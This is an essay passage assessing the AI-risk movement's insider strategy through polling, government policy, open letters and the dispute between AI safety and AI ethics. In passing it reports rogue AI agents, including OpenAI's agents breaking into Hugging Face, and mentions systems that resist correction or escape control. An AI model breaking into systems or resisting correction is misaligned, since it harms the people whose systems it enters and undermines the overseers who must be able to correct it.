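Employees have less power than he does. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and he considered talking to METR part of his job. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety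 concerns or speaking out.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary rule about confidential information or punished researchers for doing the work it had hired them to do. In both accounts, the company decides what its safety staff may tell the people who are supposed to check on it. The three also said they feared that what OpenAI had told staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That effect would be hard to measure, because employees who keep quiet leave no record.

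The day before OpenAI's announcement, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced his departure a month earlier. Researchers who leave can speak more freely and no longer add to the company's reputation. But they can no longer test its newest systems, where they might have noticed a danger that no outsider could see, and the company can replace them with people who worry less.

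That calculation changes if many people leave together. In 2015 Altman had planned bylaws under which OpenAI would need its board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023 the board used a stronger power and removed Altman, because its members no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity. Investors pressured the board, employees threatened to walk out, and after five days the board gave in and took Altman back. The employees had shown that they could overrule the board, but they had used that power to defeat its attempt at restraint.

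## Whom did the approach fail to reach?

Ordinary citizens had no way to pressure an AI company as OpenAI's employees had done, and the people who had spent years persuading researchers had done little to give them one. The insider strategy also won little support among scholars who study the harm AI already does, such as when a biased program influences who goes to prison.

### Before ChatGPT

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for GovAI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. According to GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 82% agreed that AI and robots require careful management, and only 6% disagreed. A year earlier, 88% of people in the European Union had agreed with nearly the same statement. But hardly anyone favours careless management, and the question didn't mention any trade-offs.

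On average, the same Americans placed harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 risks. Each of them saw five of the risks and judged how likely each one was within ten years and how much damage it would do. They placed cyber attacks, natural disasters and extreme weather among the most likely and most damaging.

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, 34% of respondents expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. The median respondent put the chance that someone would build them by 2028 at 54%.

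It is odd to expect such machines within ten years and fear them, yet rank AI near the bottom of a list of risks for the same period. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that people might expect the damage to come later. Many respondents may also have formed their opinions on the spot. Most of those asked which products use AI thought that Google Search and Google Translate did not.

Monmouth University in New Jersey asked Americans several identical questions eight years apart. The figures below come from Monmouth's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and Monmouth University (2023).

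| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of artificial intelligence | 70% | 91% |
| Had heard "a lot" about recent developments | 12% | 35% |
| Expected more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten human existence | 44% | 55% |

The first poll began eleven weeks after the Future of Life Institute released the Puerto Rico letter. Three in ten Americans had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", yet 44% were worried that it could threaten human existence once an interviewer had explained the term. That figure might have surprised advocates who feared looking like cranks, partly because they mixed mostly with college graduates. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people who had gone no further than high school.

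The later rise in worry is probably real. The polls had margins of error of 3.1 and 5.7 points, which gives a margin for the difference of about

$$\sqrt{3.1^2 + 5.7^2} \approx 6.5$$

points, and worry rose by 11. It is less clear why. ChatGPT was two months old by then, and 60% of Americans had heard of products like it. But in both polls, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so learning more about the subject doesn't seem to have been what worried them.

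Support for caution extended beyond the United States. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), Kelley, Moessner and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and found strong support for developing AI responsibly. But experts and officials were discussing the subject mostly among themselves. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe observed that "public opinion has not shaped much of these conversations". One of their funders was Good Ventures, the foundation behind Open Philanthropy's grants, so a main backer of the insider strategy was also paying for research on public opinion.

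### Many worried people, few of them thinking about it

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans polled in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This isn't directly comparable with Monmouth's 55%, because the wording differs and the Quinnipiac poll followed a summer of news about rogue AI agents.

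Another Quinnipiac University question did mention a drawback, and 86% of those polled wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the same poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% told another pollster in October that AI was developing "too fast".

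The researchers whom the advocates chose as their audience viewed AI more favorably than the public did. In a 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 9% of AI researchers thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a British government survey the year before.

An opinion that someone gives when asked may have little effect on how they vote. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without offering a list. In February 2026, 29% named the government and 20% immigration, followed by the economy and inflation (Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*). More people may name AI now, because the poll was taken before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

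The worry has also become partisan. In 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults YouGov polled were concerned that AI would end the human race. That year, liberals (42%) and conservatives (45%) were about equally likely to be concerned. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Some advocates had kept quiet for fear that political parties would take sides, and this split is some evidence that they were right to worry. It could also mean that they wasted the years when Democrats and Republicans agreed. Even in those years, people who shared the concern about AI didn't necessarily want the same laws. In Monmouth's 2023 poll, 70% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans wanted a federal agency to regulate AI.

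### Did keeping quiet cost anything?

In 2024 MIRI put policy and communications ahead of technical research, and set out to convince the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI. It also asked people who had "largely kept silent" about the risk to start discussing it with friends and family.

MIRI was short of people who could address the public well. Howe recalls in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that in 2023 the media wanted more interviews than MIRI could supply, especially with Yudkowsky. At the start of 2024 its communications team had two members, one of whom had done most of the work alone since 2014. Hiring didn't solve the problem quickly. The longer-serving staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers knew how to teach difficult ideas to ordinary readers, and each group often doubted the other's approach. MIRI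 missed its planned launch dates for a new website, partly because the text went through many false starts. If the advocates had addressed the public throughout the previous decade, they would probably have made these mistakes earlier, when less was at stake.

Worried citizens also had no obvious way to act. PauseAI, which organises protests against the development of more powerful AI, started only in 2023. The Puerto Rico letter contained no requests to governments, so alarmed readers could sign it but had no bill or candidate to support.

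Organisation matters because politicians hear mostly from people who care enough to get in touch. If, for illustration, 80% of a district's 500,000 voters wanted strict rules for AI but only one in 10,000 of them wrote to say so, their representative would get 40 letters. A campaign that persuaded one in 1,000 to write would produce 400 letters without changing anyone's opinion. Since so many Americans already leaned towards caution in 2015, organising them is the work that the advocates most clearly left undone.

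On the other hand, the public did hear the warnings. Newspapers treated the mild 2015 letter as an alarm, and Hawking and Musk were more famous than any campaigner the institutes could have hired. The advocates also had nothing to show people at the time. Someone who doesn't know that Google Search uses AI is unlikely to march against AI, but after ChatGPT a speaker could point to a product the audience had tried.

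An early campaign might have failed. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The message made no difference to their answers, according to GovAI's *Executive summary*. Information about the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for the military spending. The experiment tested one short message on two policies, which is much less than a campaign, but it gives no reason to think that people would have readily responded to a warning. A failed campaign could also have annoyed the researchers the advocates were trying to win over.

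Weak evidence suggests that addressing people directly can persuade them. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

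The change is smaller than it looks. Participants chose from seven ranges, which Kestin and Soares converted to midpoints, so the median could move up only in steps, and the next step above 50% was 70%. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 participants gave the same answer both times.

The study also had no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Some people may have given a higher answer out of politeness, since Soares had just finished speaking. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found the talk unconvincing, the results would overstate its effect.

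Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the argument, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. If this pattern holds more widely, people who haven't heard the argument are the easiest to persuade, and in 2015 that was most of the country. But the sample was a few people at a Harvard book talk, so it can't show how most of the country would have responded.

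### The "white guy problem"

The approach also neglected people who already thought a great deal about AI, such as Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft who studied the technology's social effects. In June 2016 she published an article in The New York Times, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", which argued that the fear of superintelligence distracted people from harm that was already happening. Her examples included a program for American courts that wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals nearly twice as often as white ones. In her view, the people who worried most loudly about superintelligence were mostly affluent white men, whom such systems rarely hurt.

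The two camps, now usually called AI safety and AI ethics, disagree about what causes harm as well as when it will come. Scholars in AI ethics tend to attribute harm to the choices of companies and governments, so they dislike accounts that blame the machine. Many also suspect that talk of extinction is good for business because it makes a product seem powerful. Transformer describes how company leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people who will build the safe version.

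That suspicion is reasonable about some executives' speeches, but it is a poor guide to what companies let their own researchers publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides.

People concerned about AI risk answer the charge of distraction by saying that a society can deal with more than one problem. They add that extinction would be irreversible, whereas people can sue over a biased program or correct it. Crawford's side can reply that a harm with identifiable victims deserves more attention than one that may never happen, especially when the victims have little power to demand that attention themselves.

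There is now some direct evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people in Britain and the United States headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias or misinformation. In a Quinnipiac University poll taken after months of news about rogue agents, 52% were still more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting by themselves. These results cover only the public's concerns, and the two camps do compete for grants and officials' time, which are more limited.

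Zhang and Dafoe offered their survey as evidence against the idea that men are the ones who worry about advanced AI. It found that women were less supportive than men of building machines that could outperform people at most tasks, though someone can oppose such machines out of concern for jobs. The finding doesn't address Crawford's complaint about who was setting the agenda.

O'Donovan and colleagues also think AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, but their survey of AI researchers found little support for either camp's priorities. Few respondents named existential risk as their main worry, and few named bias (4.5%), privacy (4%) or inequality (3.8%).

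### Who was invited

The conferences also drew people from outside AI research. Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that he rode to Asilomar in 2017 with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a UN chemical weapons inspector. Economists, lawyers and political scientists also attended, many of whom wanted to discuss autonomous weapons. A few critics of the industry came too, such as Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute with Crawford later that year.

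The people who spoke for the long-term concern were less varied. All four speakers in the Puerto Rico session on an intelligence explosion and all ten living researchers on Alexander's 2015 list were men. Women did help run the effort, including two of the Future of Life Institute's five founders. But a strategy that recruits eminent people from a field will reproduce the field's imbalances. Even in 2024, only 18% of the AI researchers who answered O'Donovan's survey were women, and the share was probably lower among the senior researchers whose names the advocates wanted.

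The narrow range of nationalities mattered more directly for AI risk. Alexander wrote that most people at Asilomar were American or European, and that some were well connected in their own governments. When they discussed how to prevent an arms race in AI, they realised they had no comparable contacts among Chinese or Russian researchers. Alexander asked any such researchers who read his blog to get in touch.

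This gap was odd because the movement's best-known scientist had organised his first panel on the subject in Beijing in 2013. Andrew Ng, who attended, was then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, but he worked in California. The participants therefore endorsed a principle against cutting corners in a race while many of their potential competitors were absent. Russell and Bengio did not start regular meetings with leading Chinese scientists about catastrophic risks until October 2023.

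In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this kind of recruitment affects a field, looking at AI safety's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argued that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other, and that the field's moral convictions are closely tied to its claims about the world. Transformer reports that AI safety researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco area, and that some outsiders deeply distrust their work.

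The insider strategy was supposed to earn trust. But the field's membership was narrow, and scholars who had never felt welcome had little reason to vouch for the field, even if it was right.

### Attempts at a truce

Some people tried to close the gap. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran research centres at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns About AI* (2019) that the two groups often needed the same research and institutions. A year later, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone pointed out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the usual labels mix up whether the systems exist yet, whether their effects are immediate or lasting, how well the harms are understood, and how extreme they are. Mass surveillance, for example, uses existing technology but could have extreme effects that last for generations.

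The technical problems can also overlap. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted it to find the sickest people, but they trained it to predict medical costs. Because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program underestimated how ill black patients were. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

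Scholars of AI ethics treat the hospital program as a case of racial bias. It is also a clear example of the badly specified goals Russell had warned about. Researchers in AI ethics and AI risk could both work on finding such mistakes. Their work stops overlapping when a system resists correction, which the hospital program couldn't do.

Researchers who were concerned about some of the same problems did not become political allies. When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, the first work its letter cited was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days the four published a reply that agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated content, but rejected its focus on hypothetical dangers as fearmongering.

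## What did scientific credentials win from governments?

The advocates had higher hopes for governments than for their critics in AI ethics, because they expected officials to listen to professors. Before 2023, officials in Washington, London and Brussels began to mention that AI might escape human control, but they didn't require anyone to address it.

### The White House asks the experts

In 2016 the Obama administration held five public workshops on AI, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and received 161 written comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report described how an intelligence explosion might leave people without control of their future, or extinct, but concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

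They argued that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and fund some research on longer-term ones. That is sensible unless some policies are worth having for the long-term risk alone. A register of the largest AI projects, for example, would be mostly a waste of money if AI could never escape control, and very useful if it could.

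The officials also assumed they had plenty of time. In a covering letter in late 2016, John Holdren and Megan Smith, who advised President Obama on science and technology, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's general intelligence in the next 20 years. Yet the council cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. Those researchers could agree with Holdren and Smith only if they thought most of that chance fell between late 2036 and 2040.

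As the insider strategy predicted, officials deferred to experts, but the experts they relied on were sceptical. The officials cited a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints some of the comments the officials received. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, told them that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligent AI, an idea he associated with Bostrom's book and with prominent people from other fields. AAAI's president had been one of the first to sign the Puerto Rico letter 18 months earlier, but an official would reasonably give more weight to the main AI society's account of what most researchers thought than to a few eminent signatures.

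Smith still wanted the government to fund a discipline of AI safety engineering. He also suggested that it consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, so that people could oversee them. The Puerto Rico letter had made no requests that specific.

The advocates got part of their research agenda into federal policy. The administration's research plan, published alongside the report, listed long-term safety as a subject for study. It covered systems that rewrite their own software, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, and ways for machines to learn human values. All three topics are also in the agenda attached to the Puerto Rico letter. The plan set no budget for this work, but MIRI called the White House's conclusions "very promising".

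Obama told *Wired* that he had asked his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought that if general AI was several decades away, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

### Support without obligations

In 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots. She warned that within a few decades AI might outgrow people's ability to control it and threaten the survival of the species. Members cut this warning before the Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017, keeping only the observation that AI might surpass human intellect in the long term. The Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose a law, and the AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing.

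British officials became more willing to mention the risk. In October 2016 a House of Commons committee recommended a standing commission on AI. In 2018 a House of Lords committee suggested a code of five principles, including that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The government acknowledged the risk most clearly in its 2021 National AI Strategy, writing that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It promised to assess such risks but gave companies no new duties.

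The California Legislature endorsed the advocates' own list of principles in *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution supporting them as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The resolution had 73 sponsors (California Legislature, *ACR 215*, 2018), and the Future of Life Institute (2018) reported that the state Senate passed it unanimously. Such a resolution records the legislature's opinion and has no legal force.

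The state Assembly approved a nearly identical resolution by 74 votes to 0 in 2023. But the last step listed in the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023) is a referral to a Senate committee, so only the 2018 resolution clearly had the support of both houses. The principles are too general to go out of date easily, and California State Assembly staff, in their analysis of the 2023 resolution, called them as relevant as ever even though six years equalled "several lifetimes" in technology.

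A bill that would have imposed costs on companies met more resistance. In 2024 California's legislators passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Hinton, Bengio and Russell publicly supported it, while LeCun, Ng and many technology companies opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. With famous researchers on both sides, he could have cited experts for either decision. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

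### A letter that demanded a ban

The advocates may have won so little because they asked for so little. A second open letter from 2015 helps test this, because it had many of the same signatories and made a specific demand. It was about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. The Future of Life Institute traces both letters to the Puerto Rico conference.

AI and robotics researchers released the second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. They called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or rare materials. If one major military power developed them, others would follow, and the weapons would become cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators.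 The signatories also feared that AI weapons could turn the public against their whole field.

This was a different worry from AI risk. Toby Walsh, who handled press enquiries about the letter, later told the Future of Life Institute that armies would use "stupid AI" that couldn't tell soldiers from civilians.

On the day the letter was released, Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for a ban, announced that the signatories included Demis Hassabis, Barbara Grosz of the sceptical AAAI panel, and more than 14 current and former presidents of AI and robotics organisations. In the campaign's later copy of the letter, 2,981 of the 20,171 signatories are AI and robotics researchers. The total number of signatories is now 34,378.

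Governments agreed in November 2013 to hold United Nations talks on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (Human Rights Watch (2013)), so the letter can't have started the talks. Nine years later, Human Rights Watch (2022) complained that the talks had produced no new rules and recommended negotiating a treaty elsewhere. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026 (Human Rights Watch (2023)).

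Support among governments grew. In 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and 42 told the expert group in Geneva that they were ready to negotiate from its existing draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). When the group finished three years of work on 5 September 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Seventy of those states were among the convention's 128 members, about 55% of the total.

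But Russia and the United States had insisted on weakening the text. The group removed references to ethics, to the design and development of the weapons, and to whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a New York forum later that month, where ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. Six governments and several organisations, including the institute, sponsored the forum.

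The negotiations didn't begin because the convention's members decide by consensus, and on 21 November the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked talks on a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), members gave the expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

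The Future of Life Institute responded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere". Campaigners against landmines and cluster bombs did this successfully, because states that want a ban can agree on one without waiting for those that don't. But the states with the most advanced weapons may never join.

Thousands of researchers made a demand about weapons, and anyone could check whether governments had met it. A majority of the convention's members came to support negotiations, though the researchers probably deserve only a small share of the credit, since diplomats, the Red Cross and campaigners did most of the work. After 11 years there is still no ban, because a few powerful states don't want one. Vague wording therefore only partly explains why the advocates won so little on AI risk. The United States, which helped block the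 weapons talks, is also home to most of the leading AI companies.

### Twenty-two words

The institute's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause eventually drew 31,810 signatures, but none of the leading laboratories paused.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a statement that asked for less but described the danger much more directly. In one 22-word sentence, the signatories wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the Puerto Rico letter, this statement was hard to sign for someone who thought extinction wildly improbable.

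The best-known signatories included at least six people who had signed the Puerto Rico letter in 2015: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Horvitz, Hassabis and Legg. They also included Altman, Amodei and Sutskever, who had attended the Asilomar conference in 2017. Horvitz's signature was particularly striking because he had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel.

The credibility that advocates had built up through earlier signatures may have had little to do with who signed in 2023. Hinton and Bengio became worried mostly because of the new language models, and Legg had been worried for years. LeCun signed in 2015 but not in 2023. The conferences more plausibly helped by making the subject familiar, so that people who became alarmed could say so without seeming eccentric.

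### From Bletchley to Paris

The British government acted quickly in 2023, starting before the extinction statement appeared. In April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the safe development of large AI models. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and the official account of their conversation mentioned "existential threats". The statement came out on 30 May, and about a week later Sunak announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety.

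The statement may have encouraged Sunak, but it can't explain the taskforce or the meeting. The people he met ran AI companies, and their influence came at least as much from ChatGPT and its rivals as from scientific standing. The insider strategy may have affected what they were willing to tell him, since it had made extinction an acceptable subject for an AI company's chief executive to raise with a prime minister.

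The summit took place in November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that imposed no obligations. They recognised that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. Britain turned its taskforce into an institute for testing such models, and the participants commissioned the International AI Safety Report.

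Binding rules came separately, from the United States and the European Union. Two days before the summit, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has lasted longer. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include losing control of a model.

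The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the act to cover general-purpose systems. This is the strongest evidence that the advocates helped to win a legal requirement. But ChatGPT appeared while the EU's institutions were still negotiating, and after that it would have been hard to write an AI law that ignored such systems.

The American government's tone changed sharply between the first summit and the third, held in Paris in February 2025. Bommasani contrasts the two vice-presidents who led its delegations. At the British summit, Kamala Harris wanted governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole. In Paris, J.D. Vance said he was there "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing statement.

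The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report had appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Hinton and Bengio were as worried as they had been in 2023, but the American administration had changed, and the new one didn't need to refute the experts to set them aside. Disagreement among AI researchers made this easier, though American administrations have also set aside climate scientists, who do agree with each other.

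The US government changed direction again in the spring of 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to the Center for AI Safety, The New York Times attributed the shift to Mythos's ability to speed up complex cyberattacks. The Commerce Department signed voluntary agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on "guardrails". The White House was also considering an executive order on oversight, though Bloomberg reported that the order wouldn't require testing.

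Some of the pressure came from people with political rather than scientific standing. More than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter from the campaign group Humans First asking the government to vet every AI model before release.

A new model thus seems to have moved the administration after two years of expert warnings had failed to. But officials worried mainly about what hackers could do with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss how to keep the most powerful models away from groups outside government control. Officials with that concern may still give little attention to AI systems that act on their own.

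### A broad public and a narrow workforce

By then the Future of Life Institute had stopped relying mainly on researchers. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump; Susan Rice, who had been Obama's national security adviser; and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 others added their names. The range of names was evidence of how widely people shared the demand, which politicians care about, though a signature like Prince Harry's was almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

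The signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for developing it. Companies now carry on while LeCun and Hinton disagree about the danger, but under the proposed prohibition that disagreement would be a reason to stop. The statement therefore gave scientists a large role, but it also gave the public a veto, which the Asilomar principles did not include.

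No major government has adopted the prohibition. One difficulty is that nobody has decided how to measure scientific consensus or public support, or exactly which systems count as steps towards superintelligence.

The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, initially more than 1,100, had a different kind of authority. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, such as ways to check that a rival has also slowed down.

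An official could learn more from these signatures than from most earlier ones, because the signatories could see their companies' unreleased systems and many would lose money if AI development slowed. But a rule that applied to every company would hurt each one less than slowing down alone, and signing was safer once senior colleagues such as Amodei had signed.

The clearest response has come from inside the industry, including Amodei's November proposals for a law. There is no public sign that the US government has agreed to build the tools. It would have to persuade other powerful states to accept limits that they could verify. In Geneva that November, it was among the states that refused to start negotiating limits on weapons.
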